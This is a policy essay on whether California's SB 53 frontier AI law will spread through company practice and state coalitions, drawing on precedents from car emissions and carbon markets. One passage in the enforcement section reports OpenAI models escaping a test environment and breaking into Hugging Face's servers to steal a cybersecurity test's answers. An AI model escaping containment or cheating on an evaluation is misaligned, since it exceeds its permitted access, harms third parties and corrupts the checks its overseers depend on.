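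## Whether companies follow a large state's rules nationwide

A state law affects other states when companies find it easier to follow the law everywhere than to treat one state differently. The political scientist David Vogel named this the California effect in his 1995 book *Trading Up*. In a public radio interview (Ma and Woods, 2022), Vogel gave limits on car emissions as the main example and also listed energy-saving appliances, hazard labels and building codes.

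Rules also spread when other governments copy them, as New York and Illinois did with SB 53. Company practice and copying can reinforce each other. In Vogel's account, German carmakers that already built cleaner cars for American buyers supported stricter limits in Europe, where French and Italian rivals would have to catch up.

California doesn't always lead other states. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a ‘California effect’ in US environmental policymaking?*, compared what states spent on reducing pollution from 1977 to 1994 and found "at best a minor role for California." This is compatible with Vogel's point about cars, because a car sold in California has to meet the state's rules for cars, while an Ohio factory can sell its goods there without meeting the state's rules for factories.

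### Bradford's conditions

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, applied Vogel's idea to the European Union in *The Brussels Effect* (2020). She gives five conditions under which companies spread one jurisdiction's rules without any other government acting.

| Condition | Cars | Frontier AI models |
|---|---|---|
| A market too large to give up | Yes. Californians buy roughly one in nine new American cars | Probably. The state has nearly 40 million people and many business customers |
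| Officials who can write and enforce the rules | Yes. The state has had a specialist air agency since 1967 | Not yet clear |
| Stricter rules than elsewhere | Usually | Stricter than most states, looser than the EU |
| A target that cannot easily move away | Yes. Drivers register cars where they live | Users stay put, but developers can move offices and computing |
| One version for every market costs less than several | Depends on the rule | True of training and published documents, less true of a model's answers |

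The second condition is in doubt for AI because California is still building its capacity. Attorney General Bonta has said his office is "beefing up" its expertise through a new AI oversight program (The Star, *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) lists basic questions the state has to settle as it implements SB 53, including how detailed a company's framework should be and how officials should sort incident reports.

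The last condition, which Bradford calls non-divisibility, explains much of what carmakers did. The National Academies recount that carmakers told Congress in 1967 they needed a single national standard for manufacturing. They then spent decades selling "49-state" cars alongside versions built for California.

Carmakers also kept some electric cars out of most of the country. Fiat sold its electric 500e only in California and Oregon, largely to meet California's quota for zero-emission cars. In 2014 its chief executive, Sergio Marchionne, asked people not to buy one because the company lost $14,000 on each sale. A company that loses that much on each car has a strong reason not to sell it nationwide.

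### The national car deal of 2009 to 2012

Carmakers eventually built one fleet to standards close to California's, but under federal rules. In May 2009, while the EPA was reconsidering California's greenhouse gas waiver, the White House announced an agreement with the state, ten carmakers and the autoworkers' union.

Under the deal, the federal government would limit new cars to an average of about 250 grams of carbon dioxide per mile by model year 2016, close enough to California's limits for the state to accept the federal standard. In July 2011, thirteen carmakers with more than 90 percent of American sales accepted a second round of standards, which regulators finalized in August 2012. These set a target of 163 grams per mile for 2025, equivalent to 54.5 miles per gallon if companies met it through fuel economy alone.

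California supplied the numbers for the deal and the threat of a second standard, but carmakers had other reasons to agree. General Motors and Chrysler were depending on a federal rescue in the spring of 2009, and after the Supreme Court's 2007 ruling on greenhouse gases, carmakers could expect federal limits anyway. It is hard to say how much of the deal they would have accepted under pressure from California alone.

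The automakers didn't stay committed for long either. The 2012 rules included a midterm review, and within weeks of Trump taking office in 2017 the companies asked him to reopen it.

### Agreements between California and manufacturers

The first Trump administration proposed freezing the standards at 2020 levels. In July 2019 Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen agreed with California to cut greenhouse gases from new cars by 3.7 percent a year from model year 2022 to 2026. The Obama rules had required roughly 5 percent, and the final Trump rules required 1.5 percent. The four companies sold about 30 percent of the country's new cars, and their promise covered all of those sales. In 2020 they signed binding contracts, and Volvo joined them.

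California's deal with carmakers is the best evidence from the car industry for a California effect that works through companies. Because of the deal, drivers in Texas got somewhat cleaner cars while the federal government was weakening its own rules. The companies also benefited, since California accepted less than its rules required and they could plan one national fleet without knowing who would win the next election.

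In August 2019 the Justice Department opened an antitrust inquiry into whether the four automakers had illegally agreed to limit what they sold. It closed the inquiry in February 2020 without taking action. John Elias, a lawyer in the department, later told Congress that political appointees had ordered the inquiry the day after Trump attacked the automakers' emissions deal with California on Twitter. Even an inquiry that ends without action can discourage other companies from signing.

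In October 2019, General Motors, Toyota and Fiat Chrysler joined the court fight over California's powers in support of the federal government, and California responded by refusing to buy their cars for its state fleet. General Motors withdrew from the case about three weeks after Joe Biden won the 2020 election. Toyota withdrew the following February, as did Fiat Chrysler, which was by then part of Stellantis. All seven companies on the two sides sold cars in California throughout, so the size of its market can't explain why they split. The timing of the withdrawals suggests that the three companies cared at least as much about who would be running the EPA as about California's market.

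By 2025 the auto industry was mostly united against California. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, whose members include Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen, pressed Congress to cancel the state's newest waiver for cars. General Motors emailed employees asking them to lobby their senators. The rule required zero-emission vehicles to make up 35 percent of model year 2026 sales. Carmakers can meet an emission limit by redesigning engines, but meeting a sales requirement also depends on whether people buy electric cars. In 2024 the zero-emission share of sales was about a quarter in California and far lower in most of the states that had copied the rule.

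California also tried a contract with truck makers, the Clean Truck Partnership of July 2023. Ten manufacturers and their trade association promised to meet the state's truck standards even if a court ruled against the state's authority to set them. In return, the state brought its limit on nitrogen oxides closer to the federal one and promised at least four years' notice of new rules.

In August 2025, two months after Congress canceled the waivers behind those standards, Daimler Truck, Volvo, Paccar and International Motors sued to escape the agreement. They said California was demanding that they comply while the Justice Department was ordering them to stop complying. The department joined the case on their side. California sued the four companies for breach of contract in October, and a federal judge then temporarily barred the state from enforcing the canceled standards through the agreement.

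Contracts helped California through a federal rollback in 2019 but did much less for it in 2025. In 2019, carmakers wanted protection against a change of government, and the state was offering easier terms than its own rules. In 2025, truck makers were trying to get out of costly promises with the federal government's help.

### AI companies' frameworks under SB 53

Anthropic was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). It published its framework on December 19, 2025, thirteen days before the law took effect. OpenAI released its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) on May 28, nearly five months after the law took effect, although it had published an earlier safety policy in 2023.

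The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI also published or updated fuller frameworks. The institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that the five companies' documents had "weak teeth." Some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions. Bullock's complaint about xAI's bare-bones framework is consistent with this finding.

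These frameworks also apply outside California. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that meet the legal definitions, wherever their users live. It commits the company not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels without adding enough safeguards. If OpenAI broke that commitment, California could seek a penalty, and any resulting caution would benefit people in every state.

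It is much less clear that SB 53 caused the companies to do this. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve that had published one by December 2025, including all five of the companies above. METR, which evaluates AI models, dates the first of these policies to September 2023, two years before Newsom signed the law.

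Outsiders had little way to check whether companies followed the frameworks they published. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) recorded Anthropic and xAI as having substantially carried out their frameworks, based on the companies' own survey answers. OpenAI was still putting its framework into practice, and the institute could not tell how far Google DeepMind and Meta had got.

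Developers also had to change little to meet SB 53's reporting requirement for new models. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a developer complies if it already includes the required information in its system cards, the documents that companies publish with new models.

The European Union is the other likely cause. Its AI Act puts duties on the developers of the most capable models, and a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet them. OpenAI wrote a single framework for both the code and SB 53. It uses California's thresholds for catastrophic harm, but it also covers "harmful manipulation," such as influence operations, which the European code includes and SB 53 does not. OpenAI therefore seems to have combined the two sets of requirements, at least on paper, and the European rules cover a wider range of risks.

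Meta refused to sign the European code, so a commitment to the code can't explain its newer framework. That is only partial evidence that SB 53 prompted the framework, because the AI Act still applies to Meta and the company published an earlier framework in February 2025, before either the code or SB 53 existed.

CSIS found that many of the same experts, companies and advocacy groups had worked on the state bills and the European code at the same time. The Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani, for example, co-wrote the California report behind SB 53 and was vice chair of a working group on the code. CSIS therefore doubts that Europe simply exported its rules, and thinks companies and governments on both continents were settling on similar practices together.

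Anthropic says SB 53 formalized what responsible developers were already doing, so that they can't quietly abandon those commitments when competition gets harder. That would be a real benefit because, according to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, each of the three leading developers walked back or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years, and no outside standard stopped them.

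However, Anthropic and OpenAI keep two sets of documents. Anthropic uses its Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53 and calls its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. OpenAI keeps its Preparedness Framework separate from the document it wrote for regulators. SB 53's duty to publish and justify changes presumably covers only the compliance documents, so a company could weaken its voluntary policy without having to explain the change to the state. The law holds a company to what it wrote in its compliance document, and the company's lawyers have good reason to leave its most ambitious promises out of that document.

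SB 53 probably caused few of these companies to start publishing safety policies. It mainly added penalties and regular reports to the state on internal use.

### Enforcement so far

California does not appear to have fined anyone under SB 53. In February 2026 a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI disputed this, and the attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation (Fortune, 2026). Companies send their incident reports and summaries of internal risk through a confidential state channel (Cal OES, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*), so the public can't easily tell how well they comply with those duties.

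A larger test came in July 2026, when two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, in an attempt to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Mission Local reported that about 700 AI agents took part. According to KQED, Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing.

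In the state's view, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report any of this. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold." LawAI, the think tank where Bullock works, concluded that three of the law's four categories of incident clearly did not apply. It thought the attack might meet parts of the fourth, which covers models that deceive their developer, but doubted that it met every part.

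California Attorney General Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September about incidents involving its models, as part of an ongoing investigation (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). His office said it was also monitoring more broadly whether AI companies comply with California's laws. Officials in other states relied on older consumer protection and privacy laws. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced a joint letter claiming that OpenAI might have violated such laws.

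For now, general laws may give states more power over AI companies than the frontier laws do. But those older laws work after something has gone wrong, and they don't specify what a developer must do while training a model.

### Customers, headquarters and staff

Critics of California's power usually attribute it to the many AI companies based there and the size of its market. In Reason's *California's Tech Regulations Could Strangle AI Innovation for the Whole Country*, Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute gave both reasons for thinking that any comprehensive AI regulation passed in California would probably become the national standard.

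California's power over carmakers came almost entirely from its customers. The big carmakers had their headquarters in Michigan, Japan and Germany, but California could regulate them because they wanted to sell cars there. Tesla moved its headquarters from California to Texas in 2021 and still has to meet California's standards for the cars it sells in the state.

Headquarters also matter less for AI than Rinehart suggests. SB 53 covers companies based outside California, so a developer would gain little by moving to Austin if it kept its Californian customers. Developers don't depend on computers in California either, since they already train large models elsewhere, as xAI does in Memphis.

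Staff are harder to move because many of the most sought-after AI researchers live around San Francisco, and California refuses to enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. A company that told them to relocate could lose them to a nearby rival. If it kept an office in California for them, the state would still have a strong connection to the company and an interest in what it did with its models there.

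A developer could also withhold a model from Californians, as companies have done in other jurisdictions. In 2024 Meta withheld a model that handles both images and text from the European Union, citing unpredictable regulation, and in 2025 the social network Bluesky blocked users in Mississippi over an age verification law. Location checks are imperfect, and a developer would also have to stop its business customers from serving Californians, but it could still keep the model out of most of the California market.

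A company would have little reason to leave California, New York and Illinois just to avoid publishing a safety framework. The three states have about 72 million residents, more than a fifth of the country's population, and leaving all of them would cost far more than complying. But if a state could delay a model for months or make a developer retrain it, a company might release the model elsewhere first, and the state's residents would have to wait.

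### Why disclosure spreads more easily than limits

Once an AI developer posts a safety framework online, people in every state can read it, and producing a second version would only add to the cost. A rule that limits the product usually costs the company more with every unit it sells under the rule. That is why Fiat published information about its electric car everywhere but sold the car in only two states.

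Companies can limit even disclosure to one state's residents if they notify people individually. The first law requiring companies to tell people that their personal data had been stolen took effect in California in 2003. When the data broker ChoicePoint admitted in 2005 that criminals had obtained its records, it first notified only about 35,000 Californians. Embarrassed when people elsewhere asked whether they were affected, it notified roughly 110,000 more. Every other state eventually passed a similar law.

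Rules about a model's answers are easier to confine to one state than rules about how a developer trains it. In January 2026 California Attorney General Bonta ordered xAI to stop creating and distributing sexual images of real people without their consent (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026). The Star reported that xAI had said it blocks users from making such images in places where they are illegal. The company could apply that filter by location without training another model, so it need not apply it in states that have no such law.

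Frazier was therefore right that a state rule on training would affect the whole country, as long as the developer stayed in the state's market. SB 53 contains no such rule, but OpenAI has asked for something close to one. On August 21, 2026, it urged California to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to strengthen security throughout development. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI did not support SB 53 until Newsom signed it, and the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025) notes that the company backed federal preemption in 2025.

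OpenAI's position resembles that of the German carmakers in Vogel's account. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI was already spending heavily on these safeguards, and it reported "great cost and delays to frontier research." A state rule would make its competitors pay for them too. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs the AI company AI Squared, says the requirements could become a "moat" protecting established companies, but that the safeguards may also be necessary.

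Both can be true, and a self-interested supporter is still useful to a legislature. But a monitoring rule would require developers to use computing power and time on each model, and no state has yet asked them to commit resources in that way. OpenAI has not said whether it would monitor its models during training if California left the law unchanged.

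## Whether coalitions of states hold together and deliver results

California, New York and Illinois have more influence over AI companies together than any of them has alone, as long as their laws stay roughly consistent. On climate, states have formed three main coalitions, which range from a promise by governors to a carbon market that extends into Canada.

| Coalition | What members commit to | How a member leaves | Members |
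|---|---|---|---|
| US Climate Alliance | Shared emission targets, with no penalty for missing them | The governor withdraws | 24 governors |
| Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative | State rules that make power plants buy emission allowances | The state repeals its rules | 11 states |
| Western Climate Initiative | Carbon markets that accept each other's allowances | The state or province ends the link or its market | California and Quebec share a market |

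### The US Climate Alliance

The governors of Washington, New York and California founded the U.S. Climate Alliance in 2017, during Trump's first term. Its members promise to work toward common targets and report their progress. In March 2026 it had 24 governors, whose states and territories hold about 55 percent of the country's population and produce 60 percent of its economic output (U.S. Climate Alliance, 2026).

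Few states have left the Alliance. Montana left in 2021 and Nevada in 2023, both after a Republican governor replaced a Democrat. The pledge was made by the governor's office, so neither new governor needed the legislature's consent to drop it. The Alliance has been stable, but membership also requires very little of a state, which can stay in even if it misses the targets.

### The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative

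The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI) requires more of its members. The states limit carbon dioxide from power plants and issue allowances, each permitting one short ton of emissions. They sell most of the allowances at quarterly auctions, and a plant must hold enough to cover what it emits over three years. George Pataki, a Republican governor of New York, proposed the market in 2003, and it opened in 2009 with ten northeastern states.

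New Jersey was the first to leave. Governor Chris Christie, a Republican, took the state out at the end of 2011, calling the program a tax on electricity that did nothing for the climate. His Democratic successor, Phil Murphy, brought it back in 2020. The environmental group NRDC reports in *Unprecedented* that Mikie Sherrill, who won the 2025 election to succeed Murphy, campaigned on staying in while her opponent promised to leave.

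Virginia joined the regional cap-and-trade pact in 2021 under a state law. Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican who called the program a hidden tax, had the state's regulation repealed and took Virginia out at the end of 2023. A judge ruled in November 2024 that he had no authority to do this. According to The Virginian-Pilot (2026), a suspension of that ruling in March 2025 kept the state out during the appeal. The dispute ended only when Democrat Abigail Spanberger became governor. In April 2026 she signed a bill requiring Virginia to rejoin, as Bloomberg Law's *Virginia Governor Signs Law to Rejoin State Cap-and-Trade Pact* (2026) reported, and the state returned on July 1.

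Virginia spent two and a half years outside the market despite a statute and a court ruling in favor of staying. A law is harder to abandon than a governor's pledge, but a governor who controls the agencies can stop carrying out the law and leave opponents to fight the decision in court for years.

Pennsylvania never took part in an auction. In 2019 Governor Tom Wolf, a Democrat, ordered his environmental agency to write the regulation needed to join the program, because the Republican legislature would not pass a law. A state court blocked the regulation in 2022 and ruled in 2023 that the allowance charge was a tax, which only the legislature could impose. In November 2025 Governor Josh Shapiro, also a Democrat, signed a budget that removed the state from the program.

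Pennsylvania doesn't fit the pattern of Republican governors leaving the market and Democratic governors rejoining it, and electricity prices better explain its exit. Bloomberg Government's *Northeastern Climate Pact's Growth Stalls as Pennsylvania Exits* (2025) found that rising bills had frightened lawmakers in states outside the market and that the market's growth had stalled. New Hampshire, by contrast, has stayed in under governors of both parties and returns most of its auction money to electricity customers.

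The market survived all these departures because when one state leaves, the others' rules still apply. In the announcement of Virginia's return, RGGI (2026) describes the program as a set of separate state markets, each resting on that state's own legal authority. To keep their rules consistent, the states review the program together and agree on a model rule, which each then writes into its own law. Virginia has until January 1, 2027 to update its regulation to match the latest version.

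### The Western Climate Initiative and *United States v. California*

Five governors founded the western coalition in 2007, and it grew to seven states and four Canadian provinces that planned to trade allowances in one market. But California was the only state to get a market running. The other six formally left in November 2011, after a recession, a change of governor in some states and the failure of carbon bills in others.

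California linked its carbon market with Quebec's in 2014, so a company in either place can use allowances from both. Ontario joined in January 2018, but a new Conservative government canceled the province's program that summer. Washington state opened its own market in 2023 and has been preparing to link it. In September 2025, with Trump back in office, California's legislature extended the state's program to 2045.

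The first Trump administration tried to break the link with Quebec. In October 2019 the Justice Department sued in *United States v. California*, relying mainly on these arguments:

- The Constitution forbids states to make treaties, and the government called the agreement a treaty.
- States need Congress's consent for a compact with a foreign power, and California did not have it.
- The link interfered with the president's conduct of foreign policy, since he was leaving the Paris Agreement and wanted a better deal.

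Judge William Shubb of the federal trial court in Sacramento rejected the federal government's challenges to California's agreement with Quebec in two rulings in 2020. He found that the agreement was far from a treaty in the constitutional sense, which covers matters like military alliances. He also found that it wasn't a compact that needed Congress's consent, because California and Quebec each kept control of their own program and could change it or withdraw. Finally, he found that the government had not shown that the agreement clearly conflicted with any federal foreign policy. The government appealed, but the Biden administration dropped the case in 2021, so no appeals court ruled on it.

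Ontario could leave easily, and the agreement survived in court, because it did not bind its members to stay. A contract that tied California to Quebec for twenty years would have made the market more stable, but it would also have been much easier for the Justice Department to challenge.

States with AI laws could use the same design. California, New York and Illinois could probably agree to share incident reports, recognize the same auditors or amend their laws together without asking Congress, as long as each could still change its own law. The ruling does not bind other courts, but RGGI's states have also worked together this way since 2009 without Congress's consent.

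### Emissions in the member states

The U.S. Climate Alliance (2025) reports that its members' net emissions fell 24 percent between 2005 and 2023, compared with 16 percent in the other states and 19 percent in the country as a whole. The research firm Rhodium Group calculated these figures from federal data. The Alliance's target was a cut of at least 26 percent by 2025. Members' emissions from electricity fell 45 percent, but those from transportation, their largest source, fell only 17 percent.

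These numbers don't show how much of the fall the Alliance caused. The starting year is twelve years before the Alliance formed, so the totals include cuts its members made before it formed. Most of the states that joined also already wanted cleaner power. Cheap shale gas replaced coal in states run by either party, the cost of wind and solar power fell everywhere, and federal tax credits paid for part of the new plants. Texas, which never joined, generates more wind power than any other state.

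A rough calculation gives a sense of scale. If the members had cut their emissions by only 16 percent, like everyone else, the national figure would have been 16 percent and not 19. So even if state policy explained the whole gap between the two groups, it would account for about three of the 19 points. (This leaves out the climate policies of states outside the Alliance, and any effect that one group of states had on the other.)

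Federal policy also helped the members. The consultancy E3, which models the Alliance's future emissions, says they depend partly on the Inflation Reduction Act, the 2022 law that expanded clean energy subsidies, and on the recent federal rollbacks. Congress cut back the act's wind and solar credits in July 2025. Rhodium Group estimates that national emissions rose 2.4 percent that year, partly because of a colder winter. The increase will have made the 2025 target harder to reach.

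The Alliance's next target is a cut of at least 50 percent by 2030. To meet it, members would have to cut emissions by almost four percentage points a year from 2023, compared with an average of 1.3 points a year from 2005 to 2023. Rhodium Group's *Taking Stock 2026* (2026) projects that under current federal and state policies, national emissions will be only 27 to 41 percent below 2005 levels in 2040. The Alliance will probably miss its 2030 target by a wide margin, and it cannot make a member do more.

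RGGI is easier to study because it has a start date, a price and neighboring states outside the program. *Why have greenhouse emissions in RGGI states declined?* (Murray and Maniloff, 2015) used statistical models to separate the program's effect from those of the recession, cheaper natural gas and other environmental programs. It estimated that the region's emissions would have been 24 percent higher without RGGI, and that the program accounted for about half of the fall in emissions since 2009.

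But some of that reduction was offset by higher emissions in neighboring states, an effect called leakage. Grid operators generally run the cheapest available plants first. If a coal plant in Maryland has to buy allowances and a gas plant in Pennsylvania doesn't, the operator will use the Pennsylvania plant more. *Leakage in regional environmental policy* (Fell and Maniloff, 2018) used data on power generation and transmission to show that coal plants inside the region ran less and gas plants in the surrounding area ran more. *California's cap-and-trade program and emission leakage in the Western Interconnection* (Lo Prete, Tyagi and Xu, 2022) put the leakage implied by those results at about 50 percent. Total emissions still fell, since gas produces much less carbon dioxide than coal.

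Together, these estimates suggest that RGGI achieved about half of what the region's own figures imply. A more skeptical study, co-written by Munasib of the University of Georgia, compared the RGGI states with a weighted blend of other states. It found that the program lowered emissions from coal but not the power sector's total. Economists disagree about the size of the effect, but there is good evidence that the market displaced coal.

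Adding members does not always solve the problem, because emissions can also leak from a new member to its own neighbors. When Pennsylvania was preparing to join, the Penn State Center for Energy Law and Policy (2021) modeled the effect and expected substantial leakage to other states on the same grid. It also expected the state's power generators as a whole to earn higher profits, because allowance costs would raise wholesale prices.

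California tried to prevent leakage by requiring companies that import electricity into the state to hold allowances for the emissions from producing it. Sellers can get around this by reshuffling their contracts. They assign power from an existing dam to California and power from a coal plant to customers elsewhere, and both plants keep running as before.

A simulation by Lo Prete and her coauthors predicted that leakage would offset 96 percent of the electricity sector's reductions in 2013 and 83 percent in 2016. When they looked at what power plants had actually done, they could not rule out leakage rates anywhere from 41 to 218 percent for 2013, or from 17 to 177 percent for 2016. A rate above 100 percent means that emissions elsewhere rose by more than California's fell. These ranges are too wide to show whether the market reduced emissions from electricity at all in its first four years.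 The estimates don't cover the other industries and fuels under California's cap.

### How a fleet average can cancel a state rule

Car standards can cause emissions to leak between states even if no factory or power plant moves. Suppose federal law limits a carmaker's new cars to an average of 200 grams of carbon dioxide per mile, and the company sells equal numbers in two groups of states, just meeting the limit in both. One group then adopts a limit of 160 grams.

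The company sells cleaner cars in those states, and its national average falls to 180 grams. That is below the federal limit, so it can sell dirtier cars, averaging 240 grams, in the other half of the country. The average of 160 and 240 is 200, the same as before, so total emissions don't fall if drivers in both halves travel the same distance.

*Unintended consequences from nested state and federal regulations* (Goulder, Jacobsen and van Benthem, 2012) simulates how emissions elsewhere would respond to the Pavley rules, California's first greenhouse gas limits for cars, which thirteen other states had moved to copy. Counting the increases elsewhere about doubled the cost of each avoided ton. The 2009 working paper of the same title estimates that from 2009 to 2020, new cars in other states would offset about 65 percent of the reduction from new cars in the adopting states. Used cars would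 offset another 5 percent, because higher prices for new cars lead people to keep old ones longer.

Better technology helped surprisingly little in the simulation. When the state rules led carmakers to invent cheaper ways of saving fuel, they used the gain to sell more large cars in the other states while still meeting the federal average.

A bigger coalition lowers the percentage that leaks. In the example above, if three-quarters of the market had the 160-gram rule, the company would need to average 320 grams in the remaining quarter to use up its federal allowance, and it might not find enough buyers for such cars. In the working paper, each gallon of gasoline saved cost $9.67 if California acted alone and $2.99 if every state adopted the rule.

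These are model forecasts that were never tested against events. The national car deal of 2009 raised the federal standard to roughly the states' level, which removed most of the offset between states. Goulder and Stavins (2011), in *Challenges from State-Federal Interactions in US Climate Change Policy*, credit the states with helping to bring about that tighter standard. So the coalition may have helped the climate more by changing federal policy than it could have through its own rules.

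Goulder and Stavins point out that the offset also disappears if federal law excludes cars sold in the stricter states from the national average, or if a federal carbon tax replaces the average. It also disappears if the federal limit is so loose that carmakers would meet it anyway, because they then have no use for the extra room the state rule creates.

That last condition now largely holds. Congress cut the fines for missing federal fuel economy standards to zero in July 2025, and the EPA repealed its greenhouse gas limits for cars in February 2026. A state limit would therefore save more carbon today than it would have under a strict federal average. But Congress has canceled California's permission to enforce its newest limits.

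### How frontier AI laws spread

The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois spread by copying, without a pledge or a shared market. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common template of definitions, thresholds and duties. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, goes further, saying the laws look like an intentionally coordinated set. New York adopted California's wording through Hochul's amendments, and Illinois then added to the shared text.

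The main addition was the yearly audit. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that New York dropped its audit requirement after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry. Illinois kept its requirement despite strong opposition from technology companies, though not from Anthropic or OpenAI.

Illinois also tried to stop companies from buying favorable audits. According to Latham & Watkins, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie payment to the findings. The auditor must list every material departure from the law and recommend improvements. These rules partly address Bullock's worry that auditors will compete to be undemanding, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor.

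The remaining differences are mostly administrative. Large developers must renew their registration every year in Illinois and every two years in New York. Illinois also requires them to publish their transparency reports in a machine-readable format. Like California, it provides for monthly updates to employees who report a danger through the company's internal channel. A developer that follows the strictest version of each clause should satisfy all three states, and Latham & Watkins expects existing compliance programs to need only modest changes before the audits begin.

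However, no mechanism keeps the texts this similar. RGGI's states revise their model rule together, but New York's new AI office can add reporting duties on its own, and California may take up OpenAI's request for stricter monitoring. If each state amended its law separately for a few years, the companies' complaint about a patchwork would become much more accurate.

Bills in at least two more states follow the same pattern. CSIS compared Massachusetts S. 2630, under which developers would disclose whether they use outside evaluators, with Michigan H.B. 4668, which would require audits. CSIS thought the Michigan bill was not close to passing. Its sponsor, Sarah Lightner, is a Republican (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

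Opponents of regulation criticize this copying between states. R Street's *AI Policy Contagion* argues that bad ideas about AI are spreading from state to state, even to conservative ones such as Texas and South Carolina, where legislators proposed versions of Colorado's AI discrimination law. But states can copy limits on regulation just as easily, and R Street itself recommends model bills from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts laws for states to copy. Montana has passed a "right to compute" law, which requires the state to show that restrictions on computing are narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and at least four other states were considering similar laws.

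### Party support and the attorneys general

Membership in the climate coalitions has mostly followed party. Nearly all the Alliance's governors are Democrats, and most of the departures from the Alliance and RGGI came after a Republican won the governor's office. California, New York and Illinois all belong to the Alliance and have Democratic governors, so their frontier AI laws could look like the work of the same coalition.

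The votes in Illinois suggest broader support. The bill passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Illinois Clears Landmark AI Safety Bill* (2026). Given each party's seat count, most Republicans in both chambers must have voted for it. The Future of Privacy Forum also observed, according to ABC News, that state legislators had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and that Republicans were among the sponsors.

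State attorneys general have cooperated across party lines too. In November 2025 Jeff Jackson of North Carolina, a Democrat, and Derek Brown of Utah, a Republican, announced a national AI task force. According to PYMNTS's *State AGs Form Bipartisan Task Force To Support Guardrails Around AI* (2025), it aims to identify new problems, develop safeguards that AI developers should follow, and give the attorneys general a standing forum to coordinate. OpenAI and Microsoft welcomed it. Utah was one of the 17 states that challenged California's car waiver in *Ohio v. EPA*, so an attorney general's office that has opposed California on climate now helps lead a joint effort on AI.

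The task force is a forum and cannot order a company to do anything. Each attorney general still has to bring cases under their own state's laws, and most states have no frontier AI law to enforce.

Forty attorneys general signed a letter against the ten-year moratorium in May 2025, and 36 signed the November letter opposing federal preemption. Cohen Seglias' *Latest Developments in Efforts by State Attorneys General to Preserve Local Authority* counts 22 Democrats, 11 Republicans and three independents from US territories among the 36. Some states missing from the letter also oppose a ban. Florida's attorney general did not sign, for example, but Governor Ron DeSantis publicly rejected the idea. Even the Senate's 99 to 1 vote against the moratorium drew on this kind of agreement about who may make the rules. Such agreement does not show what rules a Republican state would pass.

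So far no Republican-led state has enacted a law like SB 53, and White House pressure helped gut the bill in Tennessee. The states that have acted on frontier safety are as Democratic as those in the climate coalitions, and there are far fewer of them.

Unlike RGGI, the AI laws add nothing visible to anyone's monthly bills. Christie and Youngkin could campaign against a charge on electricity, but few voters will notice that a developer has to publish a safety framework. That should make the laws easier to keep under a hostile governor, although none of the three states has had one yet. A law that delayed popular products or raised their price would be much easier to attack.

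### Why an AI model leaks differently

A carmaker can send its cleaner cars to Oregon and its dirtier ones to Texas, but an AI developer usually trains a model once and sells access to that same model everywhere. If an auditor in Illinois finds that a company has been skipping its own safety tests, and the company starts running them, users in Texas benefit too.

The fleet-average offset also requires a federal average standard. Federal law sets none for AI, so making a model safer for Californians doesn't allow a developer to make it more dangerous for Texans. Congress could create the problem by judging a company on the average risk of all its models, since extra care with one could then offset less care with another. The FRONTIER Act avoids this by having outside assessors examine the risk from each model.

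State AI laws can still leak in other ways. A developer can apply a filter only in the states that require it, as xAI said it would do with sexual images. Customers can also switch to a developer that the law doesn't cover, much as grid operators turned to power plants outside the RGGI states. They have no reason to switch for now, because publishing a framework hardly affects a model's price or usefulness. If a state required expensive safeguards that made a model slower or less capable, some customers would switch, and their new developers might take fewer precautions.

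## What states have won in court against federal rollback

States also act together in court. Their most important victory over federal climate policy was *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), which forced the EPA to reconsider its refusal to regulate greenhouse gases and eventually led to the first federal limits on them.

### *Massachusetts v. EPA*

In October 1999, 19 private organizations petitioned the EPA to limit greenhouse gases from new cars, according to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Massachusetts v. EPA*. They relied on Section 202(a)(1) of the Clean Air Act, under which the EPA "shall" set standards for any air pollutant from new vehicles that it judges to endanger public health or welfare. The agency refused in September 2003, saying that greenhouse gases were not air pollutants under the act and that regulating them would be unwise at that time even if they were.

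Massachusetts, eleven other states and several cities then asked the federal appeals court in Washington to overturn the refusal. They lost in 2005 but won in the Supreme Court, 5 to 4, in April 2007.

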